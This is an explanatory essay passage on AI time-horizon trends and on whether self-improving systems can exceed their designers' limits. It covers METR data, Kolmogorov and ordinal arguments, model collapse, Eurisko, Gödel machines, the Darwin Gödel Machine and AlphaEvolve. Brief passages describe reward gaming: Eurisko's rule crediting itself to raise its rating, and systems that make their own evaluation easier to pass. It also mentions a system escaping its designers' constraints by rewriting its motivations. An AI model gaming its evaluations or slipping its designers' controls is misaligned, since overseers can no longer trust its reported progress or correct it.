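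The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasters have still had trouble keeping up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely upper limit of 40 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made this forecast look much too conservative, as Cotra admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

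In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year.

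Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Success half the time and success four times in five

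METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

If errors added up at a constant rate, as in the formula pⁿ, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes. The actual gap is larger, probably in part because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So many of GPT-5's failures were due to something about the particular task, and trying again would not have helped.

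Some work needs much more than 80 percent reliability. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 percent would give a horizon of about half a minute, but this number means little. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect model would appear never to reach 99 percent. Kwa adds that METR's 80 percent figures are not fully independent of the 50 percent ones. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon.

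METR says the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, but some readers saw them separate in early 2026. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, one reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 jumped above the existing trend at 50 percent but stayed roughly on it at 80 percent. Another suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50 percent figures.

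### Work that a program cannot grade

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and they have clear instructions and automatic grading. Kwa lists much shorter horizons for other kinds of tasks. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found similar exponential growth in horizons in other fields, starting from different levels.

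Automatic grading can also be too generous. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which an AI fixes real faults in software projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. According to METR's *Notes*, people who maintain such projects reviewed fixes that had passed and would not have merged about half of them. If 80 percent of a model's fixes pass, only about 40 percent might be good enough to use as they are. However, the models could not revise their fixes after the review, as human programmers often do.

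The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links these results to training, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

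Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on its own researchers' use of AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs trained models. The overall rate of 46 percent suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

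Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data and similar ones from Google that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculates that extrapolating the benchmark trend gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would therefore be about 12 and 9 minutes.

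Part of this gap may exist because some of the real tasks were impossible, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15 percent of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. But that would hardly explain a factor of more than 100, and the reviews of code changes also suggest that the gap is real. METR's horizons are probably a good measure of progress on well-defined software tasks but a poor forecast of how much of a person's job an AI can do.

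### What a moving limit implies

The limits of AI models on more open-ended tests have also changed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. It is the latest in a series of tests that measure how well a system learns something new. François Chollet, whose denial of general intelligence supports premise 1, began the series. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 percent.

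By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which also reports 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ because of the software around the model, so a low score on one setup doesn't necessarily measure a limit of the model itself.

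In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of computing by a single agent.

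A proof checker helps with such a search because it makes failed attempts nearly harmless. If one attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a correct proof, 10,000 independent attempts have a 99.995 percent chance of producing at least one, and the checker can identify it. This is only an illustration, since the real agents presumably shared results and so their attempts were not independent. It is unclear how much of the idea came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

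These results refute claims about particular limits, such as the claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar games or solve famous open problems, but they don't refute premise 2. Every model METR has tested fails more often as tasks get longer, though later models do better. Since most of these models share the transformer's basic design, the earlier models' limits must have come largely from their size, training or surrounding software rather than their architecture. Human engineers also did much of the work of raising those limits, so the trend is weak evidence about premise 3, which concerns what a system can do to itself.

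The trend also can't show whether there is a limit further up. Suppose one horizon keeps growing exponentially, while another starts on the same path but eventually levels off at 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. When the first reaches 40 hours, the second is at 39.8. Measurements that could be off by a factor of two can't tell them apart. METR likewise notes that when fitting curves that level off, tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimated ceilings.

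Growth in time horizons could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning and can't do that for much longer. METR's November update shows no sign of this so far, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kwa mentions an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people do would have an infinite time horizon.

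Even if scores leveled off, the test might be the cause. Benchmark scores can't go above 100 percent, and METR's older tasks could no longer distinguish between the best models. A plateau would be better evidence of a real limit if it lasted through several generations of models and occurred on tasks that people can complete but the models still can't.

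## Whether a system can outgrow what it was given

The models that METR tested improved largely because people gave them more data, more computing power and better training. Premise 3 holds that a system without such help can't raise its own limit. Matt Mahoney, Samuel Alexander and Hector Zenil have each given a mathematical argument for a version of this premise. All three arguments depend on the system receiving nothing from outside.

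### Mahoney's bound

If a program has no input and uses no random numbers, it produces the same output every time you run it. The program is therefore a complete description of its output, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than the program's length. This holds even when the output is another program, so such a program can write a successor with far more lines of code but not much more information.

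Mahoney extended this to a long line of successors, in a proof that Yampolskiy reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In Mahoney's definition, a program is recursively self-improving if it writes a second version of itself, the second writes a third, and so on without end, and each version does better at a fixed goal than the one before. To describe the nth version, you need only the first version and the number n, because you can run the versions in turn and stop at the nth. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so

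K(version n) ≤ K(version 1) + log₂ n + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. For a million versions, log₂ n is 19.9. A million rounds of self-improvement therefore add at most about 20 bits of information, less than three letters of text take up in a computer file. A billion rounds add about 30 bits.

The bound does not limit how well the versions perform. For example, suppose the goal is to name a large number, and each version writes a copy of itself with the number increased by one. The scores rise forever, although the versions differ only in that number.

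Mahoney meant the definition to exclude outside help. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) ruled out programs that change at random and are selected by a test they did not choose. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) reproduces a mailing-list exchange from later that year, in which Mahoney counted books on how to write books and genetically engineering people for larger brains as self-improvement, but not education, evolution or machine learning. So by Mahoney's own account, the bound does not cover machine learning, the method behind all current language models.

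Denis also objected that there is no real difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that changes its data. For instance, a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi keeps a constantly changing list of pending moves, and you could call that list a program rewriting itself. Mahoney agreed, and conceded that the definition did not distinguish a self-improving program from one that does better the longer it runs.

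### Information and ability

A program's description length is a poor measure of its ability. A program that records a million coin tosses gains about a million bits of information but doesn't get better at anything. A program can also become much more capable while gaining almost no information.

A chess program only a few pages long could play perfectly, given enough time. It would contain the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to its end, then work backwards to find the best move. But chess has something like 10⁴⁴ possible positions. At a billion positions a second, the program would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to look at each of them once.

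Now suppose that the program somehow finished and stored the best move for every position. The table would be astronomically long, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be tiny, because the short program generates it. By Mahoney's measure almost nothing has changed, yet a computer with the table could play perfectly at once. The search has turned information the program already had into a form it can use.

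Anyone with AlphaGo Zero's training code and the random numbers used in training could in principle regenerate the trained network, so the millions of games it played against itself gave it no information about Go that the rules did not already imply. Playing those games still made it far better at Go than any human.

Yampolskiy also gives an argument that doesn't use description length. Suppose a program can't solve some problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. Then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the agent it produces.

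This leaves out time, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity*. A machine may be able to simulate every machine it could build, but the one it builds can run much faster than the simulation. Suppose a program needs a day to write a successor that solves a certain kind of problem in an hour. The original can solve its first such problem in 25 hours by writing the successor and then running it, but only the successor can meet a two-hour deadline.

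Gains in speed can run out too. Yampolskiy imagines a program that speeds up other programs being run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster, the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes it would gain nothing more. A program that can only make small changes to its code may stop far short of the fastest possible version. A better search might find a quite different algorithm, but Mahoney's bound does not determine how much faster that algorithm would be.

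### Alexander's argument about designers

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) argues that a machine can't design a more intelligent machine if it knows its successor's code and knows that the successor is never wrong. The proof uses *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

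Alexander names ordinals with programs that print other programs. Each program names the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by the programs it prints.

| What the program does | Ordinal it names |
|---|---|
| Stops without printing anything | 0 |
| Prints the program for 0 | 1 |
| Prints the program for 1 | 2 |
| Prints the programs for 0, 1, 2, ... without stopping | ω |
| Prints the program for ω | ω + 1 |
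| Prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, ... without stopping | ω · 2 |

To get from the finite numbers to ω, you have to notice the pattern they follow and step past all of them at once. Reaching larger ordinals requires noticing more general patterns, and Alexander conjectures that each new step takes more intelligence than the last.

The agents in the argument are highly idealised. They sit in isolation with all eternity to think, everything they know is true, and a computer program could list all of it. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose program the agent knows to be valid. The proof that a designer scores higher than its successor has four steps:

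1. The designer knows the successor's code, so it can write a program that prints every ordinal program the successor knows to be valid.
2. The designer knows that the successor is never wrong, so it knows that all these programs really are valid.
3. The designer's new program therefore names an ordinal too, and this ordinal is greater than every ordinal the successor knows.
4. The designer knows this, so its own score is higher.

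A second result is that no endless line of agents can exist in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. This follows because a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, and it doesn't require accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence. For example, the first step down from ω must be to a finite number, and only finitely many steps can follow. But that number could be a billion or a trillion, so the result sets no maximum number of generations.

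The weakest assumption is that the designer knows its successor is never wrong. If a machine copies itself, the copy is exactly as intelligent as the original, so by Alexander's theorem the original can't know both the copy's code and that the copy is truthful. Alexander cites an earlier proof by Reinhardt that no such agent can know both of these things about itself. The theorem is therefore better read as a limit on certainty, since a designer can know that its successor is infallible only if the successor is weaker.

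Engineers work without this certainty. A company that trains a language model has a complete copy of its parameters and knows that the model makes mistakes, but uses it because it does well on tests. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for a design such as the Gödel machine, which changes its code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

The theorem also assumes isolation, but a successor can learn things from the world that its designer never knew. Alexander replies that if someone told the designer exactly what the successor has observed, the theorem would apply again. This shows only that the designer could keep up if it received the same information, not that the successor can't surpass the designer as it was when it did the designing. And since the measure depends on what an agent would know after an eternity of thought, a successor that thinks a million times faster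 doesn't score higher for its speed.

Alexander also describes a loophole for designers who work together. Two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not prevent the third machine from being more intelligent than both. If the two designers pooled what they know, they would count as a single agent that knows the full code, and the theorem would apply. Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law, a principle in biology that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever.

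Yampolskiy describes the opposite difficulty, that a system may know too little about itself. A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, and a system that grows more complex as it improves might become unable to understand its own design. However, a designer can change one part of a system and test the result without understanding the rest, and evolution produced better brains with no understanding involved.

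### Training on one's own output

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) studies what happens when each generation of a language model learns partly from text the previous generation wrote. In every round, a share α of the training data is real and the rest comes from the current model. The next model learns to imitate the mixture.

If a model learns only from unlimited samples of an earlier model's output, the best it can do is reproduce that model, so nothing changes. With smaller samples, chance affects what the new model learns. Suppose a model writes "sofa" half the time and "couch" the other half, and the next model copies the frequencies in a sample of its text. If "sofa" happens to make up 51 percent of that sample, the following round starts from 51 percent. After enough rounds, one of the words disappears, and later models have no way to recover it.

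The revised version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* derives how fast this loss occurs. If diversity is the chance that two random draws differ, each round with N samples multiplies it by 1 − 1/N on average. Diversity therefore halves about every 693 rounds with 1,000 samples a round, and about every 693,000 rounds with a million. For models that train on billions of words, this formula alone does not predict a rapid collapse, although real training adds other kinds of error. The more important result for premise 3 is that imitation offers no way to improve, however slow the decline is.

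Zenil's original version, from January 2026, made the stronger claim that decline is inevitable whenever the share of real data falls towards zero, whatever the architecture. The revised version no longer presents this as a universal law. If the training itself is exact, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, where α is that round's share of real data, so the outcome depends on how the corrections add up. Suppose the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. It approaches zero, but after 1,000 rounds only 0.1 percent of the original error remains. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains forever.

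This calculation ignores sampling error. If every round also adds the same amount of random error, the model drifts once the share of real data gets small enough, as in the original version. Larger samples reduce that error, so a system could limit the drift by generating more data in each round.

Zenil also corrected his claim about the remedy. He originally wrote that a search for short programs could get around the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't add information about the source it came from. In the revised version, he says that the search can't do this and can only uncover more of what the data already imply.

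Zenil calls the remedy symbolic model synthesis. A system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as an equation or a program, works out what follows from it, and tests the result against something the system does not control. In one experiment, Zenil compared loops with and without such a test. Each loop had to discover the hidden rule behind a sequence of zeros and ones. It started with eight digits and received one more in each of 14 rounds.

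| Where the new digit came from | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules found, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own current rule | 53.8% | 1 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 |
| The true sequence, at the position the loop was least sure about | 100% | 48 |

All three loops had rules that fit every digit they had accepted. The first loop kept confirming its own guess, so its consistency was no evidence that the guess was right. The other two needed very little outside information. There were only 11,250 candidate rules, and since log₂ 11,250 is about 13.5, fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify one. The loop that chose its own questions needed about five rounds on average.

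Zenil also tested whether more searching can improve predictions without more data. Each program was given the same 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. A search that averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted the digits got 75 percent right once it included long enough rules, compared with 54 percent for a small transformer trained on the same digits. As with the chess program, computation made existing information usable. However, Zenil had given the search a list of rules that included the right one, which is a strong inductive bias.

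Some researchers argue that language models already approximate Solomonoff induction, which would mean they prefer short explanations without any added search. Zenil reports measurements of 26 models on sequences built from three different digits. A predictor that gives 10 percent of its weight to a simple digit-counting method can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, behind that method. After 24 digits, every model was further behind than this on its worst sequence, with a median gap of 36.5 bits. But the models could only predict the next digit in these tests. A model that can write and run code could do the search with a program.

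This possibility matters because Zenil defines symbolic model synthesis by what it does and accepts that a transformer could do it. A language model that writes a program, runs it and revises it when an independent test fails already fits the definition. So as of 2026, the condition in Zenil's argument is at least partly met, most clearly in programming and in mathematics with a proof checker. Zenil considers it an open question whether current systems can do such synthesis reliably across many changing fields.

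### What opens a closed system

Chen and colleagues use "closed" in another sense, to describe a loop whose changes no person reviews. Such a loop can still take in outside information, for example by running a laboratory. The arguments of Mahoney, Alexander and Zenil apply only to loops that are closed to information, so a system could be completely independent of people and escape all three.

Outside help can supply information, select among the system's own ideas, or both.

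| Outside help | Does it supply information? | Does it select? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Yes, about things the system could not have worked out | Yes, when a result contradicts a hypothesis |
| New data | Yes | Only if the system holds some back for testing |
| Users | Yes, through their requests and corrections | Yes, by accepting or rejecting results |
| Software tests | A little, because they record what people want | Yes |
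| Proof checkers | No, if the system already has the axioms and rules | Yes |
| More computers | No | No, but they let the system search further |

An outside judge also adds information to a system by selecting among its variants. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants supplies about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. A million rounds could supply 10 million bits, compared with about 20 bits under Mahoney's bound. Raj's agents gain their 30 bits a round in the same way.

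A proof checker is different because its answers follow from fixed rules. A closed system could include one and keep proving new theorems for as long as it had computing power. Its proofs would add almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense, since a short program that tries every possible proof would eventually find them. But finding a proof can be a great achievement even though the axioms already imply the theorem, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove.

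More computers help in a similar way. Yampolskiy does not count buying them as recursive self-improvement, because a system with more memory of the same kind is no better at improving itself. Inventing a faster type of memory would count. In practice the difference may be small, since a system that can search for longer may find a better algorithm.

Selection is much weaker when a system evaluates its own work. Chen and colleagues cite work by Huang and others showing that, without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. They also describe a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than accuracy. Almost all the new systems in their survey use an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or a source they look up.

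Using a different model as the judge may not fully solve this problem. In Zenil's digit tests, models from the same family tended to make more similar errors than models from different families. Zenil treats this finding as exploratory, but it suggests that a judge from the same family as the system it judges may miss the same mistakes.

### How much of premise 3 remains

Premise 3 is true of facts that a system can neither observe nor work out from what it has. If nothing in a closed system's data determines whether a new drug damages the liver, the system can't find out by thinking, no matter how long it thinks. Rewriting itself or making a million copies of itself won't help.

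The information a system starts with does not fix how well it can use that information. In chess, mathematics and parts of programming, a system can start with all the rules, so it only has to search. It could in principle far surpass people in these fields without new information from outside. Legg's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

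Opening the system to an outside signal removes the restriction only if that signal stays independent. Zenil points out that a system can seem to improve because it has made its own evaluation easier to pass. The postage program that edits its list of known prices would do this. The danger probably grows as a system takes over more of its own testing, since it has more chances to change the standard without anyone noticing.

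How fast an open system can grow depends on how long it takes to get each piece of outside information. Copying what people have already written down is fast, but answering a single yes-or-no question with a clinical trial can take years. Premise 4, that outside help comes too slowly for runaway growth, depends largely on how much of the missing information can only be gathered this slowly.

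## What self-improving systems have achieved

Mahoney, Alexander and Zenil reasoned about systems that receive nothing from outside. The self-improving programs that researchers have built since the 1970s all had some outside help, even if it was only feedback on their work from a person or a test. These programs therefore test a broader version of premise 3, the claim that feedback alone won't take a system far beyond what its designers gave it.

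### AM, Eurisko and the bootstrap fallacy

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the mid-1970s, looked for interesting mathematics. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and deciding which to pursue. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its discoveries then dwindled. Its rules of thumb suited sets and simple arithmetic, and it could not write new ones for the mathematics it had reached.

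Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its rules of thumb as well. It designed the fleets with which Lenat won a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981 and again in 1982. But one of its rules got a top rating by adding its own name to the list of rules credited with each discovery, much as the postage program might edit its list of known prices. Eurisko's progress also stalled.

In 1983, Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success largely to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program, and a small change to a short program for a mathematical function often produces another meaningful function. As the programs got longer, fewer changes produced anything meaningful. Eurisko's rules of thumb were longer programs from the start. In the terms of premise 1, Lisp gave AM an inductive bias that suited elementary mathematics and little else.

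Hall reports that such failures led many AI researchers to conclude that no machine could improve itself without limit. They called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agrees that many machines had hit a limit. The early programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by random changes and selection, hit a similar limit.

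But Hall doubted that this held for all possible machines. Evolution also searches a space that grows as its products get more complex, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, some technique must keep the search manageable. That technique was still unknown, but Hall thought programmers could probably adapt it once they found it. In 2007, Hall considered automatic programming one of the least developed parts of AI, and expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models have since made programming one of AI's strongest fields, and the recent self-improving systems depend on their ability to program.

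### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from the 2000s, avoids harmful changes by rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite would serve its goal better than carrying on as before. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for such proofs, which start from axioms describing its hardware, code, goal and environment. It can rewrite any part of its code this way, including the proof search.

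Some rewrites would be fairly easy to justify, such as a new sorting routine that gives the same output in fewer steps, because the proof has to deal only with the code and the hardware. But to prove that a squared term would improve its future predictions, the postage program would need an axiom about how carriers set their prices, and nobody can supply a reliable one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from modern AI. Whether a programming agent benefits from even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a tool for running tests, depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another.

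According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language models arrived. The systems that then adopted the idea rewrote themselves without first proving that the changes were beneficial. Even a working Gödel machine could stop improving, because a good change may be unprovable from the machine's axioms or have a proof too long to find.

### AERA

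*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture that starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers. As it runs, it builds models of its surroundings and of itself, keeps those that predict well and drops those that perform poorly.

The system is "bounded" in three senses. Its mission limits what it may do. Its architecture limits what it may rewrite, and it may not change the part that manages its motivations, because a system that could do so might escape its designers' constraints. It also has limited time, memory, computing power and knowledge, so Nivel and colleagues expect its best effort rather than optimal behaviour. None of these bounds is a proven limit on how much such a system can learn.

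The prototype agent, S1, learned to hold a live conversation by watching people do it, and it communicated with more than words. This was impressive for 2013, when learning systems typically handled a few inputs and outputs. But Nivel and colleagues wanted systems that could learn many unfamiliar tasks in many unfamiliar environments, and they demonstrated the prototype on only one task. They also allowed their systems to use ready-made components for jobs such as speech recognition. They had therefore not yet shown whether the design would scale.

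### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system starts with a single programming agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), some code around it and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite everything except the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
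2. That agent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code it joins the archive and attempts more.

The run lasted 80 rounds. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults whose tests sometimes pass incorrect fixes, and on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages.

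| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

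The drop from 38.0 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot set is probably due largely to luck. With 50 tasks, a score near 31 percent has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the top scorer among many agents tends to be a lucky one. The gains are real, though, because they carry over to other models and to a benchmark the agent had never seen.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-improvement mattered. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified others. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another, the system kept only its latest version, and a single bad change then made further progress harder. Keeping an archive of earlier agents helped because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

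The changes were sensible, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. The system can't have learned much of this from the scores alone. Even if the scores had fully determined which earlier agent to modify in every round, they would have supplied fewer than 400 bits over the whole run, equivalent to about 50 letters of text. The agents learned more from the records of their failures, but the ideas presumably came from the language model, which had been trained on a great deal of text about how programmers work. This fits a mild version of premise 3, in which feedback mostly helps a system use what it already has.

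People fixed the language model, the benchmarks, the archive and the rules for choosing parent agents in advance. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still scored below the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have closed that gap.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Hyperagents go further and can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits them with gains in several fields.

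### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs other than itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and a database keeps promising versions for later rounds. The program often searches for a mathematical object rather than specifying it directly.

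They tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some of the improvements are tiny:

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

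The matrix result was the first improvement in 56 years to a method that also works on larger matrices, by splitting them into blocks. With it, the number of steps for n × n matrices grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. Fortnow and Gasarch report that OpenAI has since proved the best possible exponent to be 2.25, well below 2.79.

AlphaEvolve also contributed to its own development. It found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This made those multiplications 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AI did improve AI here, but the effect was very small, since halving the training time would take 69 such improvements in a row. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs recovers otherwise unused capacity equal to 0.7 percent of the computing power in Google's data centres.

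People give AlphaEvolve an evaluator and a starting program, and mark which parts of the code it may change. Novikov and colleagues describe this as people defining the "what" and AlphaEvolve the "how". Defining the "what" can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to pose them.

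In an outside review, the computer scientist Davis found that AlphaEvolve had succeeded on thirteen mathematical problems, variants of matrix multiplication and a handful of practical problems at Google. Nobody outside Google could use the system then, but Google now sells access and others have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's models.

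AlphaEvolve can't work on tasks that need manual experiments, because its evaluator has to run automatically. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a discovery in mathematics or theoretical computer science needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it.

### Proof checkers for quantum programs

Two projects from late 2026 applied this division of labour to programs for quantum computers. In one, described in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed designs, and an independent evaluator verified and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the new designs needed both fewer quantum bits and fewer of the most resource-intensive basic operations than the best earlier designs.

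Large quantum programs are hard to evaluate, because ordinary computers can't simulate them and today's quantum computers are too small to run them. To get round this, DeepMind built a library of quantum programs in Lean, so that teams of AI agents could prove that a new program was correct and how many resources it would need to run (Kohli, 2026, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*). The resources needed fell by a factor of 290 for one arithmetic routine, and by factors of 11, 8 and 2.5 for simulations relevant to fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism. The fusion program now needs 4,338 error-corrected quantum bits instead of 5,650, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also states that people chose the research directions, wrote the specifications and supervised the agents.

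The proof requirement that made the Gödel machine impractical turned out to be useful for quantum programs. A quantum program has an exact specification, so a proof about it doesn't need axioms about how the world behaves.

### Where evolutionary searches waste their effort

Published results usually give only the best score a search reached. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded the whole search for 121 runs of four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered 6 mathematical problems and 10 programming contests, with 100 rounds per run.

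About 30 percent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted, typically about five rounds earlier. This share grew over the run in 118 of the 121 cases. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program, which was typically only four to six steps from the starting one.

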